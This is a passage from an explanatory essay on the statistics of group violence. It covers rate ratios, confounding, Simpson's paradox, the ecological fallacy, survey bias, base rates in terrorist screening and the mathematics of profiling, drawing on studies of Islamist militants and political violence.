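A claim that a group is more prone to violence, or will be next year, goes beyond the list. Two groups with the same tendency to attack will rarely carry out the same number of attacks in a given year, just as two fair coins will rarely give the same number of heads in 100 tosses each, even if someone records every toss. The interval shows how large a difference chance could produce. Davis made a similar distinction between two headlines about the CSIS report. The Washington Post headline said that left-wing actors were responsible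 for more attacks that year, which was accurate on CSIS's coding. The Atlantic headline said that left-wing terrorism was on the rise, which is a claim about the underlying rate.

The Poisson model can apply even though attackers act deliberately, because it requires only that the number of attacks in a period depends on many small circumstances that could easily have gone differently. For example, English's plot came to light because English approached the police. If English had had a change of heart a day earlier, the left-wing count would have been four.

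The interval accounts only for this kind of chance variation. If a compiler misses attacks, mislabels a killer or divides by the wrong population, the whole interval shifts, and a larger sample won't correct the mistake.

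## From a difference in rates to a difference in propensity

A ratio that chance can't explain still describes only what a group's members did in one place and period. People who quote such ratios often want to claim that the group has a propensity for violence, meaning a lasting tendency that would also show up in other places and later years. A group's rate can understate or overstate its propensity. A group with a strong tendency towards violence might have a low rate because nothing has provoked its members, and a group with an ordinary tendency might have a high rate because its members live in a war zone.

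The argument from a rate to a propensity has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The group's members attack at a higher rate than other people.
2. The data behind this comparison are sound.
3. Other traits that differ between the groups do not explain the gap.
4. The gap would persist in other places and later periods.
5. So the group's members are more prone to violence.

Attributing the gap to a group's religion, politics or culture requires the third premise, but predicting next year's attacks does not. A group that attacks more often because it is young will probably do so next year too, but a gap caused by age would appear in any equally young group, whatever its religion, politics or culture.

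The first premise holds for some comparisons. Muslims in the United States carried out attacks at about 16 times the rate of non-Muslims from 2006 to 2015, with an interval of 9 to 26. Whether the second premise holds depends on what the data are used for. Nowrasteh's four coders disagreed mostly about whether foreign nationalists belonged on the right, and he says that deciding every disputed case against him would not meaningfully change the results. His list is therefore a reasonable basis for comparing deaths by ideology, but a poor one for comparing religions, because it doesn't record religion. Uneven detection can also distort a ratio, though it would have to be very uneven to produce one as high as 16.

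### Traits that differ between groups

A confounder is a trait that differs between two groups and also affects the outcome, so it can make group membership appear to matter more or less than it does. Age and sex are common confounders because young men commit a large share of most kinds of violence. Support for violence also varies with age and sex. The Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan Animosity and America*, which uses 73,325 survey responses, found that 5.7 per cent of Americans under 30 supported partisan violence, compared with 1.7 per cent of older people. The figures were 3.9 per cent for men and 1.7 per cent for women.

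War is another confounder. It gives people weapons and training and kills their relatives, and armed organisations recruit where there is fighting. Migration also complicates comparisons, because people who leave a country are not a random sample of its inhabitants. A visa system that requires a degree and a clean police record lets in people who were unlikely to commit crimes anywhere, while a civil war may drive out fighters along with civilians. The rate among emigrants is therefore a poor guide to the rate in their home country, and vice versa. Selection may be one reason why recent immigrants to the United States often score lower on measures of crime than more established ones.

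Researchers can remove the effect of a measured trait by standardising, which means calculating what each group's rate would be if both had the same mix of that trait. Suppose a country has two groups, C and D, and researchers count each group's attackers over ten years.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Members under 30 | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| Attackers under 30 | 80 | 24 |
| Members aged 30 or over | 800,000 | 40,000 |
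| Attackers aged 30 or over | 40 | 2 |
| Attackers per 100,000 members | 12 | 26 |

D's rate is 2.2 times C's, but in both groups the rate is 40 per 100,000 among people under 30 and 5 per 100,000 among older people. If 20 per cent of D's members were under 30, as in C, D's rate would be 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 per 100,000, the same as C's.

There is a limit to how large a gap one trait can explain. Let a be the proportion of the group with the trait, b the proportion of everyone else with it, and k the number by which the trait multiplies a person's attack rate. If membership itself has no effect,

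rate ratio = [1 + a(k − 1)] / [1 + b(k − 1)].

For D and C this is (1 + 0.6 × 7) / (1 + 0.2 × 7), or 2.2. When the trait is more common in the group and raises the attack rate, the ratio can't exceed either k or a/b. So a single trait can account for a ratio of 16 only if it is at least 16 times as common inside the group as outside it and multiplies the attack rate by at least 16.

Age fails this test in the American case. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2017 that about 35 per cent of Muslim adults were under 30, compared with 21 per cent of all adults. Even if nobody aged 30 or over ever attacked, age would explain a ratio of only 35/21, or about 1.7. Sex explains almost nothing, since roughly half of each population is male. The rest of the gap must come from something far more common among Muslims than among other Americans, or from a combination of traits. Contact with recruiters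 and propaganda from groups such as ISIS, which look for followers among Muslims, is an obvious candidate.

Adjustment can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that one province of a country is at war and the other is at peace.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Members in the war province | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Attackers there | 90 | 20 |
| Rate there, per 100,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Members in the peaceful province | 10,000 | 90,000 |
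| Attackers there | 1 | 18 |
| Rate there, per 100,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Rate in the whole country, per 100,000 | 91 | 38 |

E's rate is 2.4 times F's in the country as a whole, but F's rate is twice E's in each province. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because nine-tenths of E live in the province where both groups' rates are ten times as high as in the other. If both groups were split evenly between the provinces and kept the same rates in each, E's overall rate would be 55 and F's would be 110.

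### When adjustment removes a real influence

Someone who believes that a group's ideas lead to violence can object that, if membership causes a trait, adjusting for that trait hides part of membership's effect on violence. Statisticians call such a trait a mediator.

The right comparison between groups E and F depends on what caused the war. If a foreign army invaded the province where most of E happened to live, the war is a confounder, and comparing the groups within each province is fairer. If a political movement that most of E supports started the war, the war is one of the ways E's politics lead to attacks, and the national rates of 91 and 38 capture that effect better. The table would be the same in either case, so an analyst needs other evidence of what caused the war.

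The Norwegian conflict researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch raised this doubt about his own work. Around 2005 he and two colleagues had concluded that religion was not a significant factor in explaining how often conflicts broke out in the Middle East, and that regime type, economic growth and ethnic dominance mattered more. In *The Fire in the House of Islam*, Gleditsch (2015) asked what would follow if religion influenced these factors too. It would then influence conflicts indirectly.

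The same question applies to Karakaya (2015), who found in *Religion and Conflict* that the link between Islam and civil conflict was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included other conditions, most importantly a large youth population. A defender of the religious explanation could say that Islam encourages large families, but that claim needs evidence, and some evidence goes against it. Iran's birth rate fell from more than six children per woman in the early 1980s to about two by 2000, under a clerical government.

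The objection shows that an adjusted ratio of 1 doesn't prove a group's beliefs harmless. But the unadjusted ratio doesn't measure the effect of those beliefs either, because wars and poverty also have causes outside the group, including colonial borders, oil wealth and recent military interventions, which Gleditsch lists. An analyst should say which traits came before group membership and which may have followed from it, and give the ratio with and without adjustment for the disputed traits. Age and sex are usually safe to adjust for when comparing individuals. Income and exposure to war may be either confounders or mediators, and belonging to a militant organisation is usually a step towards an attack.

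ISIS recruitment is a hard case. Recruiters are more likely to target an American who is Muslim, so contact with them is partly a result of being Muslim. But ISIS chooses whom to target, and most Muslims reject it. Whether any resulting difference in rates reflects a propensity of Muslims depends on how far a tendency can be due to someone else's recruiting and still count as the group's own. Comparing rates can't settle that.

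### Engineers among Islamist militants

A less charged example shows how researchers can test rival explanations for a gap. In *Engineers of jihad*, the social scientists Gambetta and Hertog argue that people with a background in engineering are overrepresented among Islamist radicals. For an early study that led to the book, they listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, from 30 nationalities. They found the level of education of 284, of whom 196 had been to university, and the subject studied by 178. Of these 178, 78 had studied engineering and 34 had studied Islam, the next most common subject.

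Engineers were about 3.5 per cent of working men in the countries concerned. To guard against missing data, Gambetta and Hertog counted everyone whose education was unknown as a non-engineer. Engineers still made up 19 per cent of the 404 militants, and the usual formula gives (78/326) / (3.5/96.5), or 6.6. Since so many of the militants had been to university, a fairer comparison is with male students. Engineers were 18.0 per cent of male students and 43.8 per cent of the militants whose subject is known, which gives a ratio of 3.5.

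The researchers then checked whether engineers were over-represented in other groups:

- **Islamist plotters in the West.** On a list of 265 people linked to 36 plots, they found the subject studied by 22, of whom 13 were engineers.
- **Non-violent Islamist movements.** These had many engineers too, but also many doctors and scientists. In the violent groups, engineers outnumbered people with those other prestigious degrees by 78 to 23.
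- **Violent left-wing groups.** In Europe, Japan and Latin America these had many graduates and almost no engineers.
- **Violent right-wing groups.** These had few graduates, but 6 of the 29 with higher education in German and Austrian groups were engineers, as were 4 of 7 in the United States.

Gambetta and Hertog considered four explanations. The first was that a few founders happened to be engineers and recruited their friends. They rejected it because engineers were prominent in four clusters of militants that had grown independently, and among unconnected groups in the West. The second was that militant groups need technical skills. They found no evidence that recruiters chose people for their skills. Most attacks needed little expertise, and many engineers in Hamas were managers. The Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA built bombs with members who were largely working class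 and had little education.

The third explanation was a mindset that prefers order and clear answers. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 per cent of male engineers were both conservative and religious, and their odds of being both were seven times those of social scientists. The fourth was frustrated ambition. Engineering was a prestigious degree in the Middle East, but from the 1970s many economies could not provide the jobs that graduates expected. Saudi Arabia could provide them, and only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants whose field of study was known were engineers. If 44 per cent of Saudi militants had been engineers, as in the whole sample, a random group of 20 would include 2 or fewer engineers about once in 800 draws.

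Gambetta and Hertog concluded that the last two explanations work together. Frustration produced radical graduates, and the mindset made engineers more likely than other graduates to turn violent. The over-representation is solid, since it appeared in most of the groups they checked and held up under the most pessimistic treatment of missing data, but the explanations have weaker support. The evidence for the mindset comes mainly from American academics. In a survey of 16 mostly Western countries, engineers were no more religious than other graduates, although more of them than expected were both religious and right-wing (13.9 per cent against 9.4). The evidence on jobs relies heavily on Saudi Arabia, which differs from its neighbours in much besides its labour market. A religious studies review of *Engineers of Jihad* in Reading Religion criticised the book for sidestepping the relationship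 of jihad to Islam.

The headline of Good Authority's *This is the group that's surprisingly prone to violent extremism* made the finding sound like a fixed propensity, but Gambetta and Hertog's own account is more conditional. They attributed engineers' over-representation among Islamist militants in the West and South East Asia to the mindset alone. Radical engineers were far more numerous, however, in Middle Eastern countries where graduates could not find suitable work. In Saudi Arabia, where graduates could find such work, engineers were not over-represented. The finding also does not show that studying engineering makes people violent. First-year engineering students in the United States were already more conservative and religious than other students, so the subject seems to attract such people more than it creates them.

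### Comparing countries

The engineers' case tests the fourth premise by looking in other places, and researchers have done something similar for Muslims by comparing whole countries. The political scientists M. Steven Fish, Francesca Jensenius and Katherine Michel studied deaths in large-scale violence within states since the Second World War, excluding terrorism. According to their 2010 abstract, reprinted by Good Authority, they found no evidence of a correlation between these deaths and the Muslim share of a country's population. They judged Islamism's part in such violence to be "appreciable but not disproportionate".

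Fish later wrote a book, *Are Muslims Distinctive?*, using data from 1946 to 2007. RSIS's *Middle East Upheavals Driven more by Politics than Religion* (2016) reports that Fish found consistently low murder rates in Muslim-majority countries compared with Christian-majority ones. These findings about murder don't carry over to terrorism, which the book treats separately, as Religioscope's *Islam new study finds similarities and differences between Muslim and non-Muslim societies* (2011) points out.

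The answer also depends on the period. Gleditsch and Rudolfsen (2016), in *Are Muslim countries more prone to violence?*, found that Muslim countries were not necessarily more prone to war over the whole period since 1945, but that they have had a disproportionate share of civil wars since the Cold War ended, mainly because civil wars elsewhere declined. Rudolfsen (2015), in *Islam and Conflict*, counted six civil wars in 2012, all in Muslim countries. If there were six civil wars in Muslim countries and six elsewhere, and the six elsewhere ended, the Muslim countries' share would rise from half to all, although they would be no more violent than before.

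That explains how the share rose, but a gap in rates remains, since non-Muslim countries had no civil wars in 2012. Gleditsch and Rudolfsen also found Muslim countries over-represented in several other kinds of violence, including repression by governments. Toft's *Religion, Terrorism, and Civil Wars* (2012) reports that Islam was involved in more than 80 per cent of religious civil wars and in more religiously motivated terrorism than any other religion. Her figures cover only conflicts in which religion played a part, so they leave out most of the wars other groups fought over land, class or independence. *Do Muslims engage in more domestic conflict than other religious groups?*, using data on conflicts within states from 1950 to 1996, found Muslim groups the most violent on some measures and Christian or Buddhist groups on others.

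*Terror Per Capita* (Jetter and Stadelmann, 2017) uses regressions to estimate how the number of deaths from terrorism changes with a country's Muslim share when other traits stay the same. The deaths come from the GTD and cover 214 countries from 1970 to 2014. The table gives the change for each additional percentage point of Muslims in the population, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | No controls | Controlling for income | All controls |
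|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 0.843 (0.192) | 0.885 (0.238) | 0.402 (0.154) |
| Deaths a year per million people | 0.016 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.010) | −0.021 (0.012) |

With all the controls included, a country whose Muslim share is 36 percentage points higher has about 14 more terrorism deaths a year, but 0.75 fewer per million people. Jetter and Stadelmann attribute the contrast to population size, since countries such as Pakistan have many deaths but also very large populations.

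Dividing by population is right, but it isn't the only reason the sign changes. Without controls, the figure per head is still positive and twice its standard error. It turns negative only after the regression adjusts for traits such as democracy, schooling and trade, and Gleditsch's question about indirect influence applies to those traits. Even then, the 95 per cent interval, from about −0.045 to 0.003, includes zero. When Jetter and Stadelmann counted attacks instead of deaths, the relationship per head disappeared.

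The real uncertainty is probably larger than the standard errors suggest, because they are calculated as if each country's years were independent. Each country has a single Muslim share for all 45 years, so Iraq's years are closer to one piece of evidence about religion than to 45. The regression also gives a small country the same weight as India, and explains only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in deaths per head.

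In the same data, Nicaragua has the highest death rate from terrorism, with an average of 66.7 deaths a year per million people, followed by El Salvador with 57.2 and Iraq with 36.9. The deaths in Nicaragua and El Salvador come mostly from the civil wars of the 1980s. Few people would now expect Nicaraguans or Salvadorans to be the most likely to commit terrorism, so a very high rate over several years can reflect a war more than a lasting tendency.

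### Twenty per cent of attacks and 23 per cent of people

Jetter and Stadelmann also made a comparison that they admitted was simplistic. *Looking at terror attacks 'per capita' should make us rethink beliefs* (2017), their article for general readers, says that Islamist groups had carried out about 20 per cent of terrorist attacks worldwide since 11 September 2001, while about 23 per cent of the world's people were Muslims. They inferred that a Muslim group is less likely than a non-Muslim one to be behind an attack, but this would be true of any group with less than half of the attacks. Their claim that Muslims are no more likely than non-Muslims to be terrorists must be tested with the rate ratio, which is (20/80) / (23/77), or 0.84.

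This result depends on unattributed attacks. In the GTD data for 1970 to 2017 that Jasko and colleagues used, 45 per cent of attacks had no identified perpetrator. If the same proportion applies here, and the 20 per cent is a share of all attacks, Islamist groups carried out 20 of every 55 attributed attacks.

| Islamist groups' share of the unattributed attacks | Their share of all attacks | Rate ratio |
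|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.8 |
| The same as their share of attributed attacks | 36% | 1.9 |
| All | 65% | 6.2 |

The article's comparison is equivalent to the first row, which assumes that Islamists carried out none of the unattributed attacks. The ratio would reach 1 if they had carried out only 7 per cent of them.

The other problem is that a group of Muslims is not necessarily an Islamist group. The Kurdistan Workers' Party in Turkey and the Baloch separatists in Pakistan have recruited mostly from Muslim populations, but they fight for national causes. A count of attacks by Muslims has to include their attacks. If these attacks were another 3 per cent of the world total, that alone would bring the ratio to 1, and if they were 10 per cent, it would be 1.4.

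So the comparison doesn't show that Muslims attack less often than other people, nor do the corrections show that Muslims are more prone to violence. Much of the world's terrorism since 2001 took place in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, so exposure to war could explain a ratio of 1.9 or more. The ratio also depends on the period. For attacks since 1970, Jetter and Stadelmann put the share of groups that identify as Muslim at 10 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 0.4 on the same assumptions.

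### From countries to individuals

Jetter and Stadelmann wrote that they did not aim to show any causal relationship. They nevertheless concluded that their regression refutes the idea that individuals in Muslim countries are generally more prone to terrorism. The regression concerns deaths in countries, and inferring a pattern among people from a pattern among their countries is the ecological fallacy, because the two patterns can differ.

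The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). American states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of −0.526. Among individuals the correlation was positive, at 0.118, so immigrants were somewhat more likely than the native-born to be illiterate. Both results hold because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate.

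Totals for a place rarely determine what happened inside it. As *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* explains, the same total numbers of deaths and of people exposed to a risk can come from many different combinations of who was exposed and who died. Suppose that two countries have a million people each. Group G makes up 10 per cent of the first country, which has 20 attackers, and 50 per cent of the second, which has 60. If each group had the same rate in both countries, G's rate g and everyone else's rate h, per million, would satisfy

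0.1g + 0.9h = 20 and 0.5g + 0.5h = 60.

The solution is g = 110 and h = 10, which would make G appear 11 times as violent as the other group, but the totals are equally consistent with G producing no attackers at all. Members of the other group might attack more often where G is numerous, because they fear it or compete with it for power. We can rule this out with the equations only if we assume that each group behaves the same way everywhere, which is what someone arguing for a propensity is trying to prove.

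The fallacy can favour a group or count against it. A low death rate in Muslim countries doesn't show that Muslims commit few attacks, because a country's deaths include those caused by its minorities and by foreigners, but exclude those its citizens cause abroad. Nor can we infer much about most Muslims from wars in Muslim countries. Rudolfsen found that only three of the ten countries with the most Muslims had a civil war in 2013. Those three had 18 per cent of the world's Muslims, and the other seven had 49 per cent.

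### Asking people about violence

A survey avoids some of these problems. It measures individuals, including people who never attacked anyone, and records their age, sex and beliefs, so a researcher can adjust for those differences. If propensity is a tendency inside people, asking them about it seems more direct than waiting for them to act.

Surveys can overstate support for violence, however. Earlier polls found that between 8 and 40 per cent of Americans supported political violence. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, suspected that many of these answers came from people who weren't paying attention. A common question asks how far violence by one's own party is justified and offers five answers, four of which count as support, so a person who picks at random will be counted as a supporter 80 per cent of the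 time. In one of the experiments, 31 per cent of participants couldn't identify the state where the attack they had just read about took place. If nobody supported violence but 31 per cent answered at random, the survey would report support of 0.31 × 0.8, or 24.8 per cent.

Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments with 4,904 people. They described specific acts, such as a man driving a car into political opponents, and tested whether participants remembered what they had read. According to the Polarization Research Lab's summary of the version published in 2022, the median estimate of support for political violence was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in earlier surveys. Support was lowest for assault and murder, and higher for minor property crimes.

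Careless answers can also create a gap between groups. Suppose that 2 per cent of each group truly support violence, that 10 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second answer at random, and that a random answer counts as support 80 per cent of the time. Measured support will be 9.8 per cent in the first group and 25.4 per cent in the second, so the second will look 2.6 times as likely to support violence. In the experiments, inattention made the relationship between support for violence and the personal traits linked to it look about four times as strong. Part of any age difference could come from young people who click through a survey quickly.

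People who do pay attention may understand the question differently from the researcher. Kennedy (2025), in *Maybe we’re not so keen on political violence*, used an AI interviewer to ask people to explain their answers, then used AI to sort the explanations.

| Statement or question | Agreed | Meant violence in the present-day United States |
|---|---|---|
| Force is justified to remove President Trump (Democrats) | 33% | 8% |
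| The military is justified in stopping protests against Trump's agenda (Republicans) | 29% | 2.6%, against peaceful protesters |
| Violence for political goals is ever justified (everyone) | almost 15% | about 3% |

Many Democrats had been thinking of legal removal from office, and many Republicans of the National Guard stopping riots. People who said that violence could be justified mentioned the American Revolution and the French Resistance. The first two rows can't rank the parties, because Democrats and Republicans often understood the question differently. The follow-up interviews may also have changed some minds, since IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Kennedy's institute at Ohio State University, reports that answers became more polarised after clarification.

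Survey answers also change with events. Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025) reports that support for partisan murder was around 3 per cent in the weeks before Charlie Kirk's assassination and fell to 1 per cent in the weeks after it, among both Democrats and Republicans. A lasting tendency should not shrink by two-thirds in a few weeks, so a single poll is weak evidence of such a tendency. The same article describes a study in which nearly 20 per cent of people would accept sharing the location of the politician they thought was doing the most harm. How violent a group looks depends on which act the survey asks about, much as it depends on which attacks a dataset includes.

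Approval of political violence is only loosely related to committing it. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* describes the link between attitudes and behaviour as well established, but warns that people who support violence may never commit it. Westwood and colleagues cite a count of 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019. If 2.9 per cent of the country's 260 million adults support such violence, there are about 7.5 million supporters, or one incident a year for every 157,000 of them. Differences in supporters' opportunity, recruitment or nerve could easily matter more than a difference in the level of support. Two groups with equal support could therefore have very different attack rates, and a group with more support could have the lower rate.

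## What a group's rate says about one member

Even with a sound attack rate for a group, a security officer deciding whether to search a member, or a neighbour wondering whether to fear one, still needs to know what the rate implies about that person. This depends on two numbers that are easy to confuse. Relative risk, which a rate ratio measures, is how many times as likely a member is to attack as someone outside the group. Absolute risk is the probability that the member will attack.

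In the GTD's figures for 2006 to 2015, Muslims in the United States carried out attacks at about 16 times the rate of non-Muslims. The country had about 2.8 million Muslims on average, and the 17 attacks by Muslims come to one a year for every 1.6 million, compared with one a year for every 26 million non-Muslims. The difference is about 0.6 attacks a year per million people.

The ratio would also be 16 if 80 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another had some trait. Someone who assumed that a member of the first group had that trait would usually be right, but assuming that any given American Muslim would carry out an attack that year would have been wrong in 1.6 million cases for each case in which it was right.

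### The highest rate a group can have

By Bayes' theorem, a group's rate is its share of the attackers multiplied by P(attacker) / P(group). The share can't be more than 1, so

P(attacker | group) ≤ P(attacker) / P(group).

The two sides are equal when every attacker belongs to the group. The upper limit depends only on the number of attackers and the sizes of the group and the population, so it holds however the people compiling the data label the attackers.

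Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, estimates in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (2021) that about three people in every 100 million in Western countries become jihadist terrorists, or "global neojihadis" as he calls them, each year. If all of them came from a group forming 1 per cent of the population, that group's rate would be 100 times higher, or three per million a year. The other 999,997 in every million members would not become terrorists that year.

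Muslims are more than 1 per cent of the Western population, so their highest possible rate is lower than that of a group making up 1 per cent. In *Misunderstanding Terrorism*, Sageman counted 66 jihadist plots in Western countries from 2002 to 2012, involving 220 people, or about 22 people a year. The Intercept's 2017 review of the book, also titled *Misunderstanding Terrorism*, says he put the Western population at 700 million, including 25 million Muslims. Even if every plotter was Muslim, the rate was 22 in 25 million, or 0.9 per million a year.

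Sageman left out sting operations and non-violent offences such as fundraising, and he may have missed some plots. If the true number of attackers were ten times his estimate, the upper limit for a group with 1 per cent of the population would be 30 per million a year. At 3 per million a year, about 1 member in 6,700 would become a terrorist at some point over fifty years. Even at ten times that rate, the figure would be 1 in 670, so more than 99.8 per cent of the group would never become terrorists.

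The same method gives a ceiling for political groups. Nowrasteh lists 208 politically motivated killers of every ideology in the United States over 51 years, or about 4 a year in a population that averaged some 280 million. If all of them had supported a party backed by 30 per cent of the population, about 1 in 20 million of its supporters would have become a killer each year.

Most members of a group can be attackers only if the group has fewer than twice as many members as there are attackers. With 22 jihadist plotters a year in the West, the group would need to have fewer than 44 members. A terrorist cell could be that small, but no religion, nationality or party could.

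### Screening at a very low base rate

Governments rarely act on group membership alone. They look for signs such as travel, contacts and online activity, and hope that these will separate the few attackers from everyone else. The success of such a test depends on its sensitivity, the proportion of attackers it flags, and its specificity, the proportion of other people it clears. If b is the proportion of attackers among the people tested, the number of innocent people flagged for each attacker flagged is

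(1 − specificity) × (1 − b) / (sensitivity × b).

If the base rate b is 3 per 100 million and sensitivity and specificity are both 99 per cent, there are 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.00000003), or about 337,000, false positives for each true positive.

| Who takes the test | People tested | Attackers among them | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
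| The whole population | 100 million | 3 | 2.97 | 1 million | 337,000 |
| Only a group with 1% of the population and all the attackers | 1 million | 3 | 2.97 | 10,000 | 3,400 |

If every attacker belongs to the group, which is the most favourable assumption, testing only its members cuts the false alarms to a hundredth. Even then, only one in 3,400 of the people flagged is an attacker. For half of them to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about 3 in every million innocent members.

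Sageman's book applies the same reasoning to an imaginary sweep of all 25 million Muslims in the West. In it, the police have a profile that picks out every terrorist and is wrong about only 1 per cent of innocent people. They catch all 22 of that year's terrorists and jail 250,000 Muslims by mistake, more than 11,000 for each terrorist.

Sageman made a similar argument in *Expert Report of Marc Sageman* (2023), written for a lawsuit by immigrants whose applications the US government had subjected to extra security checks. In his example, a population of one million includes 100 terrorists. A test that flags every terrorist and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag those 100 and about 10,000 innocent people, so less than 1 per cent of those flagged would be terrorists. With only one terrorist in the million, the share would be 0.01 per cent. Terrorists are even rarer in the United States,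 where Sageman counted 49 Islamist terrorists from 1999 to 2018, including the 19 hijackers of 9/11, or one per 134.7 million people a year.

Sageman also doubts that any test comes near 99 per cent. For the US Air Force he studied more than 300 people who had carried out political violence in France and England, and compared them with peers whom the authorities had suspected but who never turned violent. According to his *Declaration of Marc Sageman in Opposition to Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015), the only behaviour that reliably distinguished the two groups, such as getting explosives, came in the last day or two before an attack. He concludes that indicators drawn from terrorism research mostly pick out outspoken sympathisers who would never commit violence, and that pursuing them takes resources away from real threats and leads to harassment and unfair prosecutions.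 In his 2021 article he adds that scholars who help devise the indicators have a moral duty to teach officials about this.

### Replies to Sageman

The FBI answered Sageman in the 2015 case over the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights. In *Declaration of John Giacalone*, Giacalone (2015), then head of the bureau's National Security Branch, wrote that analysts start from people already identified as known or suspected terrorists because of what they have done, not from the general population. The proportion of attackers in that much smaller pool should be far higher than 3 per 100 million, so the figure of 337,000 doesn't apply to it. This is a good reply to the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the list is accurate. Giacalone gave no estimate of the proportion of attackers in the pool or of how often analysts are wrong, and he argued that statistical models would not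 improve their judgement.

He had a stronger argument when he said that a list may deter or prevent attacks. Sageman reports that, to his knowledge, none of the 49 terrorists in his American count had been on a watchlist, and takes this as a sign of poor sensitivity. But this is another case of selection on the outcome, because his count includes only people who carried out attacks or came close to it, and would miss anyone the list stopped early.

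False alarms can also be acceptable if they do little harm. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false, yet people keep their alarms because the inconvenience is small and a real fire is deadly. The article also describes a 2017 football final in Cardiff where police face-recognition software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for wanted people. Of these matches, 2,297 were wrong. Thirteen false matches for each correct one may be acceptable if an officer can rule them out by comparing two photographs, but not if each match leads to an arrest.

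The costs can be put into the screening sum. Suppose that stopping an attacker is worth $1 billion, that the test costs t dollars a person, and that checking someone it has flagged costs f dollars, including the cost to that person. Testing 100 million people a year catches 2.97 attackers, worth about $30 for each person tested, so the scheme pays if

t + 0.01 × f < 30.

A free test would break even if each follow-up cost $3,000, which would pay for an interview but not a month in jail. The calculation is also correct only if the follow-up always recognises the attacker, which is optimistic if there is no evidence beyond the indicators that flagged him.

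Combining several indicators can help more than improving one. A person's odds of being an attacker after a test are their odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result for an attacker divided by its probability for anyone else. A positive result from a test with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.01, or 99.

| Positive results | Odds of being an attacker |
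|---|---|
| None | 1 to 33 million |
| One | 1 to 337,000 |
| Two | 1 to 3,400 |
| Three | 1 to 34 |
| Four | 2.9 to 1 |

Someone who fails four such tests is therefore probably an attacker, even though the base rate has not changed. But the multiplication is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. People who read extremist websites are also more likely to have friends who read them and to have posted about them, so three tests for these habits would mostly flag the same harmless people.

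Group membership is an indicator, and its likelihood ratio has a ceiling too. For a group with 1 per cent of the population, the ratio can be no higher than about 100, even if every attacker is a member, so membership is at most about as informative as failing one 99 per cent test. Evidence about conduct has no such limit. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* notes that rare things aren't always hard to find, because they may have features that clearly set them apart. Building a bomb is such a feature, but Sageman found that features like this tend to appear only shortly before the attack.

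### Why screening in proportion to risk wastes effort

A screener who accepts all this might still search members of a higher-risk group more often. The computer scientist William Press showed that searching people in proportion to their risk, so that someone nine times as likely to be a terrorist is nine times as likely to be searched, can be no better than searching people at random. In his model (Press 2009, *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*), one person in a population of N is a criminal, and the screeners know exactly how likely each person is to be the one. As at an airport checkpoint, they don't keep track of whom they have already searched.

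Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the criminal and qᵢ the probability that any given search picks person i. If person i is the criminal, finding him takes 1/qᵢ searches on average, so the expected number of searches is the sum of pᵢ / qᵢ over everyone. Random searching sets every qᵢ to 1/N, where N is the number of people, and the sum is N. Searching in proportion to risk sets qᵢ equal to pᵢ, which makes every term 1, so the sum is again N. Profiling finds a high-risk criminal sooner and a low-risk one later, and these effects cancel exactly because the screeners keep searching the same innocent members of the high-risk group.

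The sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so someone nine times as likely to be the criminal should face three times as many searches. To see the size of the gain, suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 are each nine times as likely to be the criminal as anyone in the other 900. That group then has an even chance of containing him.

| Rule | Searches spent on the group | Average searches if the criminal is in the group | Average searches if he is not | Overall average |
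|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 25% | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |

The best rule saves a fifth of the searches, but it would save only about 8 per cent if the group made up 1 per cent of the population and had 16 times everyone else's rate. Press told Scientific American's *Face Value* that he did not see the result as an argument for milder profiling. He said the small benefit reopens the question of whether profiling is worth the harm to society, and he thinks it is not. The economist John Knowles, who has published on racial profiling, said in the same article that earlier work had tended to assume there was no waste from repeated searches.

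The result depends heavily on the screeners not remembering whom they have searched. If they could keep a list and search each person once, starting with the group, they would find the criminal after about 300 searches on average, compared with 500 in random order. Press also counts the searches needed to find the criminal eventually, but airport staff have to stop an attacker on the one day he flies. If all 1,000 people pass through once and the staff can search 100 of them, searching the whole group would catch him half the time, and searching at random would catch him 10 per cent of the time. These figures assume that attackers don't react. If an organisation knew that only group members were searched, it could send someone else, and the chance of catching him would be zero.

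Press's proof therefore shows that accurate risk estimates don't automatically justify searching people in proportion to risk, but not that targeting never works. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that officers who frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon could find almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, including far fewer of minorities. In that case the probabilities are estimated for each person, and weapons are much more common than terrorists.

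### Accurate statistics and unfair judgements

A policy of suspicion and a belief about a person need separate justifications. A political scientist wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that anyone who assumes a person is a terrorist because he is Muslim is almost certainly wrong. A reader objected that some mistakes do more harm than others, so a belief that is usually wrong might still be worth acting on. The political scientist replied that a policy of treating innocent people with suspicion might conceivably be justified, but the belief would still almost certainly be false about any given Muslim.

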